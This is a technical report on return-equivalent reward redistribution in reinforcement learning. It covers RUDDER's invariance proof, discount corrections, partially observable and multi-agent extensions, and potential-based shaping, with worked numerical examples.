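# Return-equivalent reward redistribution and when it preserves optimal policies

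## Delayed rewards and what it means to move them

Reward redistribution is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The technique changes when rewards arrive during a run but keeps their sum the same. It is mainly used in tasks where a reward comes long after the decision that earned it, such as a game that gives a score only at the end. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) introduced the technique under this name in *RUDDER* and explained why it can be safe. If every run keeps its total reward, every policy (way of choosing actions) earns the same on average as before, so the best policies stay the best. They call two decision processes return-equivalent when they differ only in their rewards and give every policy the same expected total.

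### States, actions and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state $s$ and picks an action $a$. It then receives a number, the reward $r$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. An episode, or trajectory, is a run of states and actions from start to end, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

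Many textbooks discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ times its size. The value of a reward then depends on when it arrives, which complicates moving it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore set $\gamma = 1$ for their learning algorithms, and returns in this report are also undiscounted unless otherwise stated.

Because both the policy and the environment may involve chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different days. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return, an optimal policy. To get there it helps to know how good each action is in each state. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected sum of rewards from a step onward, given the state and action at that step and the policy that the agent follows afterwards:

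$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,].$$

An action's value does not include rewards received before that step. An action with zero immediate reward can still have a high value if it leads to high rewards later.

Most methods for computing these values rely on the Markov property, which means that the current state and action contain everything in the past that helps predict the next state and reward. Whether the property holds depends on how the state is defined. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose state is a single camera image. The robot may be moving at different velocities when it captures two identical images, so the same action can lead to different places. The property therefore fails unless the state also includes the velocity or a few earlier images.

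Where the property holds, action values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,Q^\pi(s',a') \mid s,a\,],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward of the step itself and $a'$ is the action that the policy picks in the next state. The equation replaces a sum over the whole future with one reward and one further value, and so lets a program work out values from the end of the episode backwards.

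### A choice between three actions

In the small example used throughout, the agent starts by picking action A, B or C. Action A always leads to state X. Action B leads to state M with probability 0.9 and to state W with probability 0.1. Action C leads to M with probability 0.1 and to W with probability 0.9. One more step follows, in which the agent has no choice, and then the episode ends and the agent receives its reward.

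| First action | State reached | Probability | Reward for the first step | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | M | 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| B | W | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | M | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| C | W | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The last step is worth 10 in X, 10 in M and 0 in W. The first step gives no reward, so the value of each first action is the expected value of the last step: 10 for A, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for B, and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 for C. The optimal policy therefore always picks A.

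The choice is harder for an agent that does not know the odds. A run through A and a run through B and M both return 10, but so does one run in ten through C, which is by far the worst choice. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the general difficulty as telling lucky outcomes from those caused by informed decisions. It traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Delay makes the problem worse because more decisions and chance events come between an action and its result.

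### Why late rewards slow learning

The most direct way to estimate an action value, called Monte Carlo estimation, is to try the action many times and average the total reward that follows each time. The estimate is correct on average, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that it has high variance because each sample includes every random reward up to the end of the episode.

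In the example, returns after B have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9, or a standard deviation of 3, while the true gap between A and B is only 1. The agent has to try B about 36 times before the standard error of its average return falls to 0.5, half of the gap. If every episode also ends with a coin toss that adds or subtracts 10, regardless of the agent's choice, the variance after B rises to 109 and the same precision takes about 436 tries.

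Arjona-Medina and colleagues write this build-up as a recursion. With $\sigma^2(s,a)$ for the variance of the return after a state and action,

$$\sigma^2(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}[r \mid s,a] + \mathrm{Var}[Q^\pi(s',a') \mid s,a] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(s',a') \mid s,a].$$

The noise in an estimate of the return has three parts: the noise in the immediate reward, the noise from where the agent goes next, and the average noise of everything after that. Because of the last part, randomness at one late step affects the estimate for every earlier state and action that can lead to it. The number of states that a single noisy reward affects can grow exponentially with the delay.

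Temporal-difference learning avoids most of this noise by bootstrapping: it estimates a value from the next reward plus the current estimate of what follows. After each step the agent makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,],$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one sample moves the estimate. Only one reward and one transition enter each update, so the variance is low. The price is bias, since the estimate for the next step may be wrong, and at the start of training it usually is.

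When the reward comes late, that bias takes a long time to disappear. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, all estimates start at 0, and the agent always picks A. In the first episode, the estimate for A does not change, because the first step gives a reward of 0 and the estimate for X is still 0. At the end of that episode, the estimate for X rises to 1. The estimate for A rises to 0.1 in the second episode and 0.28 in the third, and it eventually approaches 10. The effect of the reward moves back one step per episode and shrinks by nine tenths at each step.

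Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove more generally that if all estimates start at zero and the only reward comes at the end, the first update to reach a step $i$ places before the last is $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the reward, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With a reward of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first update to a step ten places before the last is one ten-billionth. Eligibility traces, a common remedy, keep a fading record of recent steps so that an error at the end can correct all of them at once. The record fades by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step, where $\lambda$ is a setting below 1. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a step fifty places back receives about half a percent of the correction.

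They conclude from the size of the first update that temporal-difference learning needs a number of updates exponential in the delay. The theorem does not establish this, because later episodes keep adding to the first tiny update. On a chain of steps with no branches, an estimate ten places before the last reaches half its target after a little over a hundred episodes (again with $\alpha = 0.1$), which is slow but far fewer than ten billion. They make the claim for a harder case, in which chance and exploration keep changing the agent's path, but the proof does not follow the later updates there either. Bootstrapping is also not always slower than Monte Carlo estimation. It converged faster and from less data in Richard Sutton's original 1988 demonstration, on a random walk over five states.

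### The watch repairer's accounts

Moving the reward can avoid both problems. Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduce the idea with the example of someone who repairs and sells pocket watches and must decide whether a particular brand is worth repairing. The sale price is known and the repair cost is immediate, but the delivery cost comes later and varies with weather and traffic. Repairing the brand is profitable if the sale price exceeds the average repair cost plus the average delivery cost. A repairer who waits for the final accounts of each watch has to average over all the variation in delivery costs.

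Suppose instead that the repairer knows the average delivery cost for the brand and books it together with the repair. The expected cost still to come is then zero, so the repairer can decide whether to repair by averaging only the costs booked at the time of repair. Some deliveries will still cost more than the average and others less, and the repairer must book the difference when it occurs to keep the total correct. *Blog post to RUDDER* describes this as a ledger of expected reward that pays out as soon as the expectation changes. A flat tyre on the delivery truck is booked as a separate entry, so it does not count against the decision to repair.

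However, this requires knowing the average delivery cost. RUDDER trains a neural network on completed episodes to predict the return, and uses changes in the prediction to decide which steps get reward. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes a related approach, using networks to divide an episode's reward among its steps.

### One scheme that keeps the total and one that does not

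A reward redistribution, in the strict sense, is a procedure that assigns new rewards to the steps of an episode while keeping the episode's return, or its expectation given the episode, unchanged. A simple one for the A/B/C example gives half of the final reward for the first step and half at the end. A different change, which many designers would find just as natural, keeps the original reward and adds a bonus of 2 for arriving in M, as a sign of progress.

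| Episode | Original rewards | Half early, half late | Bonus of 2 for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then X | 0 + 10 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| B or C, then M | 0 + 10 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| B or C, then W | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Under the halved rewards, the values of the three first actions are still 10, 9 and 1. Under the bonus they are 10, 10.8 and 1.2, so B now has a higher value than A. An agent that learned these values perfectly would always pick B and earn 9 per episode under the original rewards, when it could have earned 10. The training curve would not show this loss, because the agent's score on the new rewards goes up.

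B overtakes A only when 0.9 × (10 + bonus) exceeds 10, which requires a bonus above about 1.11. A bonus of 1 also changes the total but leaves A ahead, 10 to 9.9. A changed total therefore does not prove that the best policy has changed, but whoever made the change has to check it against the gaps between action values, which the agent has yet to learn. Potential-based shaping, an older technique, avoids this check by adding rewards that cancel over the episode except for terms at its start and end.

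### What a practitioner has to settle

The first thing to check is whether a redistribution preserves the total reward, and whether that total is discounted. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the original payment of 10 after A is worth 9, because it comes one step late, while the two halves are worth 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. Halving the payment therefore preserves the undiscounted sum but changes the discounted one.

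Redistribution can also change what the rewards depend on. In the halved scheme, the first reward after B depends on the next state as well as the action, since it is 5 if the agent lands in M and 0 if it lands in W. Other schemes make a late reward depend on an early action, so the reward at M differs depending on whether the agent took B or C. The state M then no longer contains everything needed to predict the reward, so the rewards lose the Markov property they had in the original task.

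Whether such rewards help also depends on the learning algorithm. An algorithm that judges the first action by averaging whole returns gains nothing from the halved scheme, because the returns and their variance are unchanged, so B still takes about 36 tries. An algorithm that bootstraps does gain. At a learning rate of 0.1, a single episode through A raises its estimate for A from 0 to 0.5, while the original rewards would have left it at 0.

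## Proving that a redistribution keeps the optimal policies

A policy's expected return is the average return over episodes, weighted by how likely each episode is under that policy. If a redistribution changes neither the return of any episode nor these probabilities, every policy keeps the same expected return, so the optimal policies stay the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove this in a few lines in the appendix to *RUDDER*. Most of what a user has to check is in the definitions.

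### The definitions

In a Markov decision process (MDP), both the next state and the reward have the Markov property. Arjona-Medina and colleagues need a wider class, the sequence-Markov decision process (SDP). An SDP is a finite decision process with Markov transition probabilities and a Markov policy (one that depends only on the current state), but its rewards may depend on other parts of the episode. It therefore covers redistributions that give a different reward in state M after B than after C. Every MDP is also an SDP.

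With $v^\pi$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and a tilde for the original process, return-equivalence means that $\tilde v^\pi = v^\pi$ for all $\pi$. Two SDPs that differ only in their rewards are strictly return-equivalent if the expected return is also the same for every complete episode $\tau = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_T, a_T)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde G \mid \tau] = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \tau],$$

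where $\tilde G$ and $G$ are the sums of the original and the new rewards. The expectation averages over whatever randomness remains in the rewards after fixing the states and actions.

A reward redistribution has to be a fixed procedure, but it may spread either the return the agent actually got or the expected return given the states and actions. The choice matters when the reward is noisy, as when a hidden coin toss adds or subtracts 10 at the end of the three-action example. After action A, the actual return is 20 or 0, while the expected return is always 10. Spreading the expected return removes the coin toss's noise from the agent's training data, so the number of tries needed to judge action B falls from about 436 back to about 36. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore recommend using the expected return when it is available, but someone first has to know or learn it.

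The theorem assumes a fixed redistribution, but RUDDER keeps retraining its network, which changes the redistribution during learning. The theorem still applies to each version separately, and since every version keeps the same totals, a policy's expected return is the same under all of them. Estimates for individual steps can differ between versions, so those the agent learned under an old version may be wrong under the new one.

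### From equal totals to an equal ranking

The probability that a policy produces a particular episode is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \underbrace{p(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{T-1} p(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)}_{\text{environment}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\prod_{k=0}^{T} \pi(a_k \mid s_k)}_{\text{policy}}.$$

No reward appears in this product. Two processes that differ only in their rewards therefore give every episode the same probability under the same policy. A policy's expected return is the average of the episode returns, weighted by these probabilities, so if the processes are strictly return-equivalent,

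$$\tilde v^\pi = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde G \mid \tau] = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid \tau] = v^\pi.$$

If every policy has the same expected return in two decision processes, the processes have the same optimal policies, because an optimal policy is one with the largest expected return. A reward redistribution by definition preserves each episode's return, or its expectation, so the new process is always strictly return-equivalent to the original and has the same optimal policies. Potential-based shaping is a special case if its extra terms at the start and end of the episode cancel.

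Arjona-Medina and colleagues state the result for optimal policies, but the equation holds for every policy. Each policy keeps its exact expected return, so the ranking of policies and the gaps between them stay the same. In the three-action example, a policy that picks B and C equally often earns 5 on average, both under the original rewards and after halving them. This is useful because trained agents rarely reach the optimum. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the best under the new rewards also falls 0.5 short under the old ones. Likewise, if a small neural network cannot represent the best policy, the best one it can represent is the same under both sets of rewards.

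The argument also works for policies with memory, because replacing $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ with a probability that depends on all earlier states and actions still leaves no reward in the product. However, this extension needs strict return-equivalence. The weaker kind is not enough if it has been checked only for policies without memory.

Suppose a fair coin toss puts the agent in a left or a right room. Both rooms lead to the same corridor, where the agent presses a red or a blue button. The original task gives no reward for anything. The new task gives 1 for pressing red after the left room and −1 for pressing red after the right room. An agent that sees only the corridor cannot tell which room it came from, so its expected return is 0 in both tasks, whatever it does. The tasks are therefore return-equivalent for all such agents. But an agent that remembers the room can press red only after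 the left one and earn 0.5 on average, which was impossible in the original task. Anyone who trains an agent with memory should therefore compare the total rewards of individual episodes, which differ between these two tasks, because equal expected returns for memoryless policies don't guarantee that the optimal policies with memory stay the same.

The proof also requires that rewards not affect how the episode unfolds. If an episode ends as soon as the agent has collected 100 points, giving points earlier makes episodes shorter, so the original and redistributed processes no longer differ only in their rewards. Episodes must also end, or at least reach a state after which no more reward arrives. Otherwise, a redistribution could keep postponing a reward and never give it.

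### Halfway through an episode

The equation compares policies from the start of the episode. Lemma A3 in the appendix extends it to any opening part of an episode, $h_t = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t)$. After a given opening, the chances of the various continuations are the same in both processes, and each completed episode has the same expected return. Averaging over the continuations gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde G \mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid h_t].$$

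The original and redistributed rewards have the same expected total for the whole episode, including rewards the agent has already received, but the expected reward still to come can be very different. The table splits each expected total into the amount received so far and the amount still to come, for the original rewards and for two schemes that give half or all of the final reward as soon as the agent lands in M or W.

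| Opening of the episode | Original: paid + to come | Half on landing | All on landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, before landing | 0 + 9 | 0 + 9 | 0 + 9 |
| B, then M | 0 + 10 | 5 + 5 | 10 + 0 |
| B, then W | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

Every row has the same total in all three columns, but after the agent reaches M, the remaining reward is 10, 5 or 0, depending on the scheme.

Two actions available at the same point of an episode therefore keep the same difference in expected return. Given enough data, a learning algorithm that judges an action by the return of the whole episode will rank the actions as before. The lemma does not guarantee this for an algorithm that bootstraps or counts only rewards after the action, and some redistributions cause such algorithms to rank actions wrongly.

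Arjona-Medina and colleagues also use the theorem in the opposite direction, to turn a task with immediate rewards into one that pays everything at the end. The final payment then depends on what happened earlier, so they add the running total of rewards, $\rho$, to the state, which makes the new task an MDP again. They show that the value of an action in the delayed task is

$$\tilde q(s, \rho, a) = q(s, a) + \rho.$$

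If the agent has already earned 3 and its two options are worth 7 and 4 from here on, their values in the delayed task are 10 and 7. The earlier reward raises both by the same amount, so the choice between them does not change. If the state did not include the running total, the final reward would vary for reasons the agent could not observe.

The lemma also depends on strict return-equivalence. In the two-room task, an opening that goes through the left room to the red button has an expected total of 1 under the new rewards and 0 under the old, even though every memoryless policy has the same expected return under both.

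### Rescaling the return

Optimal policies depend only on how policies rank by expected return, so a redistribution can preserve them without keeping the expected returns equal. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore remark that return-equivalence could be generalized to processes whose expected returns are related by a strictly monotonic function, $\tilde v^\pi = f(v^\pi)$. The function has to be increasing, because a strictly decreasing one, such as $f(x) = -x$, is also strictly monotonic but would make C the best action in the three-action example. Squaring, which is increasing for nonnegative numbers, changes the expected returns of A, B and C from 10, 9 and 1 to 100, 81 and 1. Always picking A remains the best policy, although the gap between A and B grows from 1 to 19.

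The remark is hard to use in practice because a reward function can depend only on the current episode, not on the average over all the episodes a policy might produce. A designer can instead transform the return of each episode, but this has different consequences.

Suppose one policy always earns 10 and another has an even chance of earning 0 or 18. The second earns 9 on average, so the first is better. If we square the return of each episode, the first policy gets 100 every time, while the second gets 0 or 324, which averages 162. The second policy now ranks higher, even though squaring preserves the order of any two episodes with nonnegative returns.

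The reversal happens because the average of the squares is not the square of the average. A linear function $f(x) = ax + b$ with $a > 0$ preserves the ranking, because $\mathbb{E}[f(G)] = a\,\mathbb{E}[G] + b$. Any smooth nonlinear function will reverse some pair of policies. If $f$ curves upward, as the square does, an even gamble around some amount has a higher average $f(G)$ than the amount itself, and this remains true if the gamble's payoffs fall slightly. The sure amount has the higher value if $f$ curves downward, as a logarithm does, even when the gamble's payoffs are raised slightly.

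A test can easily miss the problem. Squaring the episode returns in the three-action example gives average returns of 100, 90 and 10, so the ranking stays the same. The only possible returns in that example are 0 and 10, and a straight line can join any two points, so squaring has the same effect as multiplying by 10. A straight line also fits any transformation of the returns in a task that ends in just a win or a loss. Testing a curved transformation on such a task therefore doesn't show whether it preserves the ranking when more than two returns are possible.

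Transforming individual rewards can also change which policies are optimal. For their Atari experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues modified a baseline algorithm that replaced each reward by its sign. This made a reward of 100 count the same as a reward of 1, so an agent did better by collecting two rewards of 1 than one of 100. They divided the rewards by the current maximum instead, which keeps the ratios between them. They also warn that an increasing transformation of the rewards is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

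Adding a constant to the reward is safe only if it adds the same total to every episode. A constant added at every step does this when all episodes have the same length. Otherwise, it rewards the agent for making episodes longer or, if the constant is negative, for cutting them short.

### What changes under a discount

The proof works for any definition of the return, as long as the redistribution preserves the return that the agent maximizes. If the agent discounts later rewards, the redistribution must preserve each episode's discounted sum of rewards rather than the undiscounted sum.

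An agent chooses between two actions, each followed by one more step. One action leads to a reward of 10 and the other to a reward of 9.5, both at the second step. With a discount factor of 0.9, these rewards count as 9.0 and 8.55. If a redistribution moves the 9.5 to the first step and leaves the 10 where it was, both undiscounted sums stay the same, so the redistribution would be valid at $\gamma = 1$. But with the discount factor of 0.9, the 9.5 now counts in full while the 10 still counts as 9.0, so an agent that maximizes the discounted return picks the worse action.

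The correction follows from requiring the moved reward to count the same as before. A reward $r$ at step $k$ contributes $\gamma^k r$ to the discounted return, and a reward $r'$ at step $j$ contributes $\gamma^j r'$. Setting the two equal gives

$$r' = \gamma^{\,k-j}\, r.$$

The 9.5 has to shrink to 9.5 × 0.9 = 8.55 when it moves to the first step, which restores the original order. If a procedure splits a reward, each piece needs its own factor. To move half of the 10 to the first step, for instance, the procedure should pay 4.5 there and leave 5 at the second step, which gives 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. In general, the condition for each episode is

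$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R_{t+1} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \tilde R_{t+1},$$

or the same equality between expected values given the episode.

The factors become extreme when rewards move many steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving a reward fifty steps earlier shrinks it to about half a percent of its size, and moving it fifty steps later multiplies it by about 194. The algebra is still correct, but rewards of such different sizes can make a neural network hard to train.

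Leaving out the correction does not always do harm. The scheme that halves the final reward in the three-action example raises the discounted values of A, B and C from 9, 8.1 and 0.9 to 9.5, 8.55 and 0.95. Each rises by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when rewards move further in some episodes than in others. This usually happens with methods that look for the decisive steps of an episode, because those steps come at different times.

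A practitioner also has to decide whether the goal is the discounted sum of rewards or the plain sum. Often it is the plain sum, and discounting is only used to make training more stable. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives fifty steps from now counts for about 0.05, so the agent would give it up for an immediate reward of 1. The correction preserves that preference, which a practitioner who cares about the plain sum doesn't want. The clean solution in that case is to train without a discount. Moving rewards earlier without correcting them may reduce the distortion, since they then count at closer to full value, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the optimal policies stay the same.

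### Which methods train with a discount

Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume $\gamma = 1$ in RUDDER's theory and report using it in all of their experiments. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022), RUDDER's best-known successor, replaces the neural network with a technique from bioinformatics that aligns a few successful demonstrations to find the events they share. The paper relies on strict return-equivalence and also reports using $\gamma = 1$ in all experiments.

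*Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) presents AREL, a method for teams of agents. The paper defines the agents' goal with a discount factor but trains the redistribution so that its undiscounted sum matches the reward at the end of the episode. These are consistent only if $\gamma = 1$. Some of the paper's episodes, battles in the video game StarCraft, can last 250 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at the end of such an episode would count for only about 8 percent of the same reward at the start. The invariance theorem therefore cannot be relied on when AREL is combined with a discounted learning algorithm, unless the correction is added.

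In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train with a discount, $\gamma = 0.9$, and include the correction. They build test tasks for agents with memory, and one family of tasks delays every reward by a fixed number of steps. To compensate for a delay of $k$ steps, they divide the reward by $\gamma^k$, the formula above for a reward that moves later. For a delay of eight steps, this multiplies the reward by about 2.3.

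However, their formula for the end of the episode contains an error. The final reward has to include the delayed reward due at the last step, which the agent earned $k$ steps earlier, and all the rewards that would otherwise arrive after the end. The printed formula omits the one due at the last step. With five rewards of 1, no discount and a delay of two steps, it drops the third reward, so the new rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, which add up to 4 instead of 5. The agent would have no reason to act well at the step whose reward is missing. Adding the missing term to the final sum fixes the formula. Testing a procedure on an episode in which every reward is 1 is a quick way to catch such errors.

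### Hidden states and several agents

In many tasks the agent sees only part of the state, as the robot with the single camera image does. Such a task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the agent's policy may use the whole history of observations. Wang and colleagues call two POMDPs return-equivalent if they have the same observations, actions and starting distribution, the same probabilities for the next observation given the history, and the same expected return for every policy from every first observation. They prove that return-equivalent POMDPs have the same optimal policies.

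Because the definition already includes equal expected returns, their proof needs only the last step of the argument. Anyone who proposes a particular redistribution still has to show that it meets the definition, and the easiest way is to show that every episode keeps its total reward. The definition doesn't require every total to stay the same, however. For example, adding or subtracting 1 according to a fair coin toss after the last action changes every episode's total but no policy's expected return. Wang and colleagues' comment that return-equivalent POMDPs have the same total rewards and differ only in their timing is therefore slightly stronger than the definition.

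When states are hidden, a redistribution can also change the optimal policy if the agent observes its own rewards. Suppose an agent has to guess the result of a hidden coin toss and gets 10 at the end for a correct guess. A redistribution gives a reward of 1 at the start if the coin shows heads and subtracts it at the end. The total reward is unchanged, and an agent that ignores its rewards still gets 5 on average. But an agent whose network takes the latest reward as an input can infer the coin toss from the early reward and get 10. Under the original rewards, that agent would have to guess again. The invariance proofs rule this out by letting policies depend on observations and actions but not on rewards, so this condition is worth checking whenever a network takes the last reward as an input.

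Xiao and colleagues extend the theorem to teams of agents that share one reward and each see only part of the environment. They model these teams as decentralized partially observable sequence-Markov decision processes (Dec-POSDPs), which have several agents, hidden states and rewards that need not be Markov. They call two Dec-POSDPs return-equivalent if they differ only in the reward function and have the same return for every trajectory of observations and joint actions, which corresponds to the strict version in RUDDER. In the proof, they assume a given initial state and write the probability of a trajectory as a sum over all sequences of hidden states that could have produced it. This probability again doesn't depend on the rewards, so every joint policy has the same expected return in both processes.

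The proof assumes that each agent acts only on its current observation, which is stricter than necessary. The agents that Xiao and colleagues train on StarCraft use a recurrent network, which carries information over from earlier steps. The result still holds for them, as it does for a single agent with memory, because the original and redistributed rewards give the same return on every trajectory.

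The proof also assumes that what the agents see and do fully determines the return. If the reward depends on something hidden, the same observed trajectory can end in different returns, but their expected value can replace the return. This works because the hidden states do not affect what a policy does after a given series of observations. The policy's probabilities therefore cancel out of the probability of each hidden sequence given the observed trajectory, so the trajectory's expected return is the same under every policy.

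For StarCraft, Xiao and colleagues train the agents on a blend of 80 percent redistributed reward and 20 percent original reward, which still arrives at the end of the episode. On one map, the win rate was about 10 percent lower with the redistributed rewards alone than with the best blends. If both versions add up to $R$, the blend keeps the optimal policies because it also adds up to $0.8R + 0.2R = R$. The same holds for any blend of valid redistributions whose weights add up to 1. The theorem does not cover schemes that divide the reward among the agents, since each agent would then maximize its own share instead of the team's total.

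These results don't show how easily an agent will find the best policy. Wang and colleagues tested how delayed rewards affect learning with a task in which the agent sees a random number between 0 and 1 and must identify which of eight intervals contains it. Each correct answer earns 1, and an episode has 256 steps. Delaying the rewards doesn't change the best policy, which is to name the interval containing the number. They trained agents for a million steps, with ten runs per setting, using PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly). Scores fell as the delay grew, and networks with memory did no better than a network without it. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, longer delays did not steadily lower the scores.

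## Redistributing reward with a potential function

Potential-based shaping adds an extra reward to the original one at each step, usually to encourage progress towards a goal. A poorly chosen extra reward can lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride around its starting point in circles of radius 20 to 50 metres.

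Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of states in which each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If each forward move also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can earn more by going back and forth forever than by finishing. Subtracting 3 for each move back fixes this, because the two moves then earn −2 in total, as in the original task.

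### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalized this cure in 1999. They assign a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$, and add to each reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Their theorem guarantees that if $F$ has this form, the shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original, whatever the transition probabilities and rewards are. For any other $F$, there are transition probabilities and rewards for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original. Without a discount, every policy must also eventually reach an end state, whose potential should be 0.

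The first part follows from adding up the shaping rewards. If an episode passes through the states $s_0, \dots, s_n$, their discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and the discount factors match. Only the terms for the two ends remain. Starting the sum at a later state $s$ gives the effect on action values. If the final potential is 0, the shaping rewards from $s$ onward add up to $-\Phi(s)$, so with a tilde for the original task,

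$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \tilde Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that this shift applies to every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

The second part is easiest to see without a discount. Suppose going from any state $s_1$ straight to the end state $e$ earns the same total shaping reward as going there through any other state $s_2$. Then $F(s_1,s_2) = F(s_1,e) - F(s_2,e)$, which is the required form with $\Phi(s) = -F(s,e)$. So if $F$ does not have this form, either two such routes have different shaping totals or two actions with the same outcome have different shaping rewards. If a task makes the agent choose between the two, and the option with the lower shaping total earns slightly more of the original reward, shaping reverses which option is optimal.

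In the three-action example, a bonus for arriving in M does not have the required form, because the agent keeps the bonus when it leaves M. A bonus of 1 still left A ahead, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem guarantees only that such a bonus does harm in some task.

In the second part of the theorem, $F$ is fixed before the rewards are chosen to make adding $F$ change the optimal policies. This order is easy to get wrong. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* correctly add that the transition probabilities must be free to vary, but they also list multiplying all rewards by a constant as a special case of the theorem. Doubling the rewards amounts to adding $F = \tilde R$, which is usually not a difference of potentials. Doubling still preserves the optimal policies because this $F$ changes whenever the rewards do, instead of being fixed in advance.

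### The two ends of the episode

Shaping can preserve the optimal policies without preserving the return of any episode. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the average potential of the starting state. The agent does not choose where it starts, so the differences in expected return between policies stay the same. But shaping is a reward redistribution in the strict sense only if the terms for the start and the end cancel in every episode. The simplest way to ensure this is to set both potentials to 0.

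In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent has to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each move goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the reward still to come. On a 10-by-10 grid, the starting corner is 18 moves from the goal, so its potential is −22.5, and shaping adds 22.5 to the return of every episode. Comparing total rewards before and after shaping would therefore show a mismatch in every episode, even though the optimal policies stay the same.

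The potential at the end needs more care because the agent can influence where and when an episode ends. Without a discount, giving every end state the same nonzero potential adds the same amount to every episode, but with a discount the amount depends on the episode's length. If the end states have a potential of 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, an episode of two steps gains 8.1 and an episode of ten steps gains about 3.5, so the agent has a new reason to finish early. Training code can also leave a potential in the return when a time limit cuts an episode short, because the agent then never takes the step into an end state.

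In the three-action example, suppose the start and the end have potential 0, states X and M have potential 10, and there is no discount. The table shows the shaped rewards for three treatments of state W.

| | $\Phi(W) = 0$ | $\Phi(W) = 50$, cancelled at the end | $\Phi(W) = 50$, not cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then X | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| B or C, then M | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
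| B or C, then W | 0 + 0 = 0 | 50 − 50 = 0 | 50 + 0 = 50 |
| Values of A, B and C | 10, 9, 1 | 10, 9, 1 | 10, 14, 46 |

With a potential of 0 in W, the agent gets the whole reward as soon as it lands. A potential of 50 in W is badly wrong, since W is the worst state, but the values stay the same as long as the last step subtracts the 50. If the last step doesn't subtract it, C becomes the best action.

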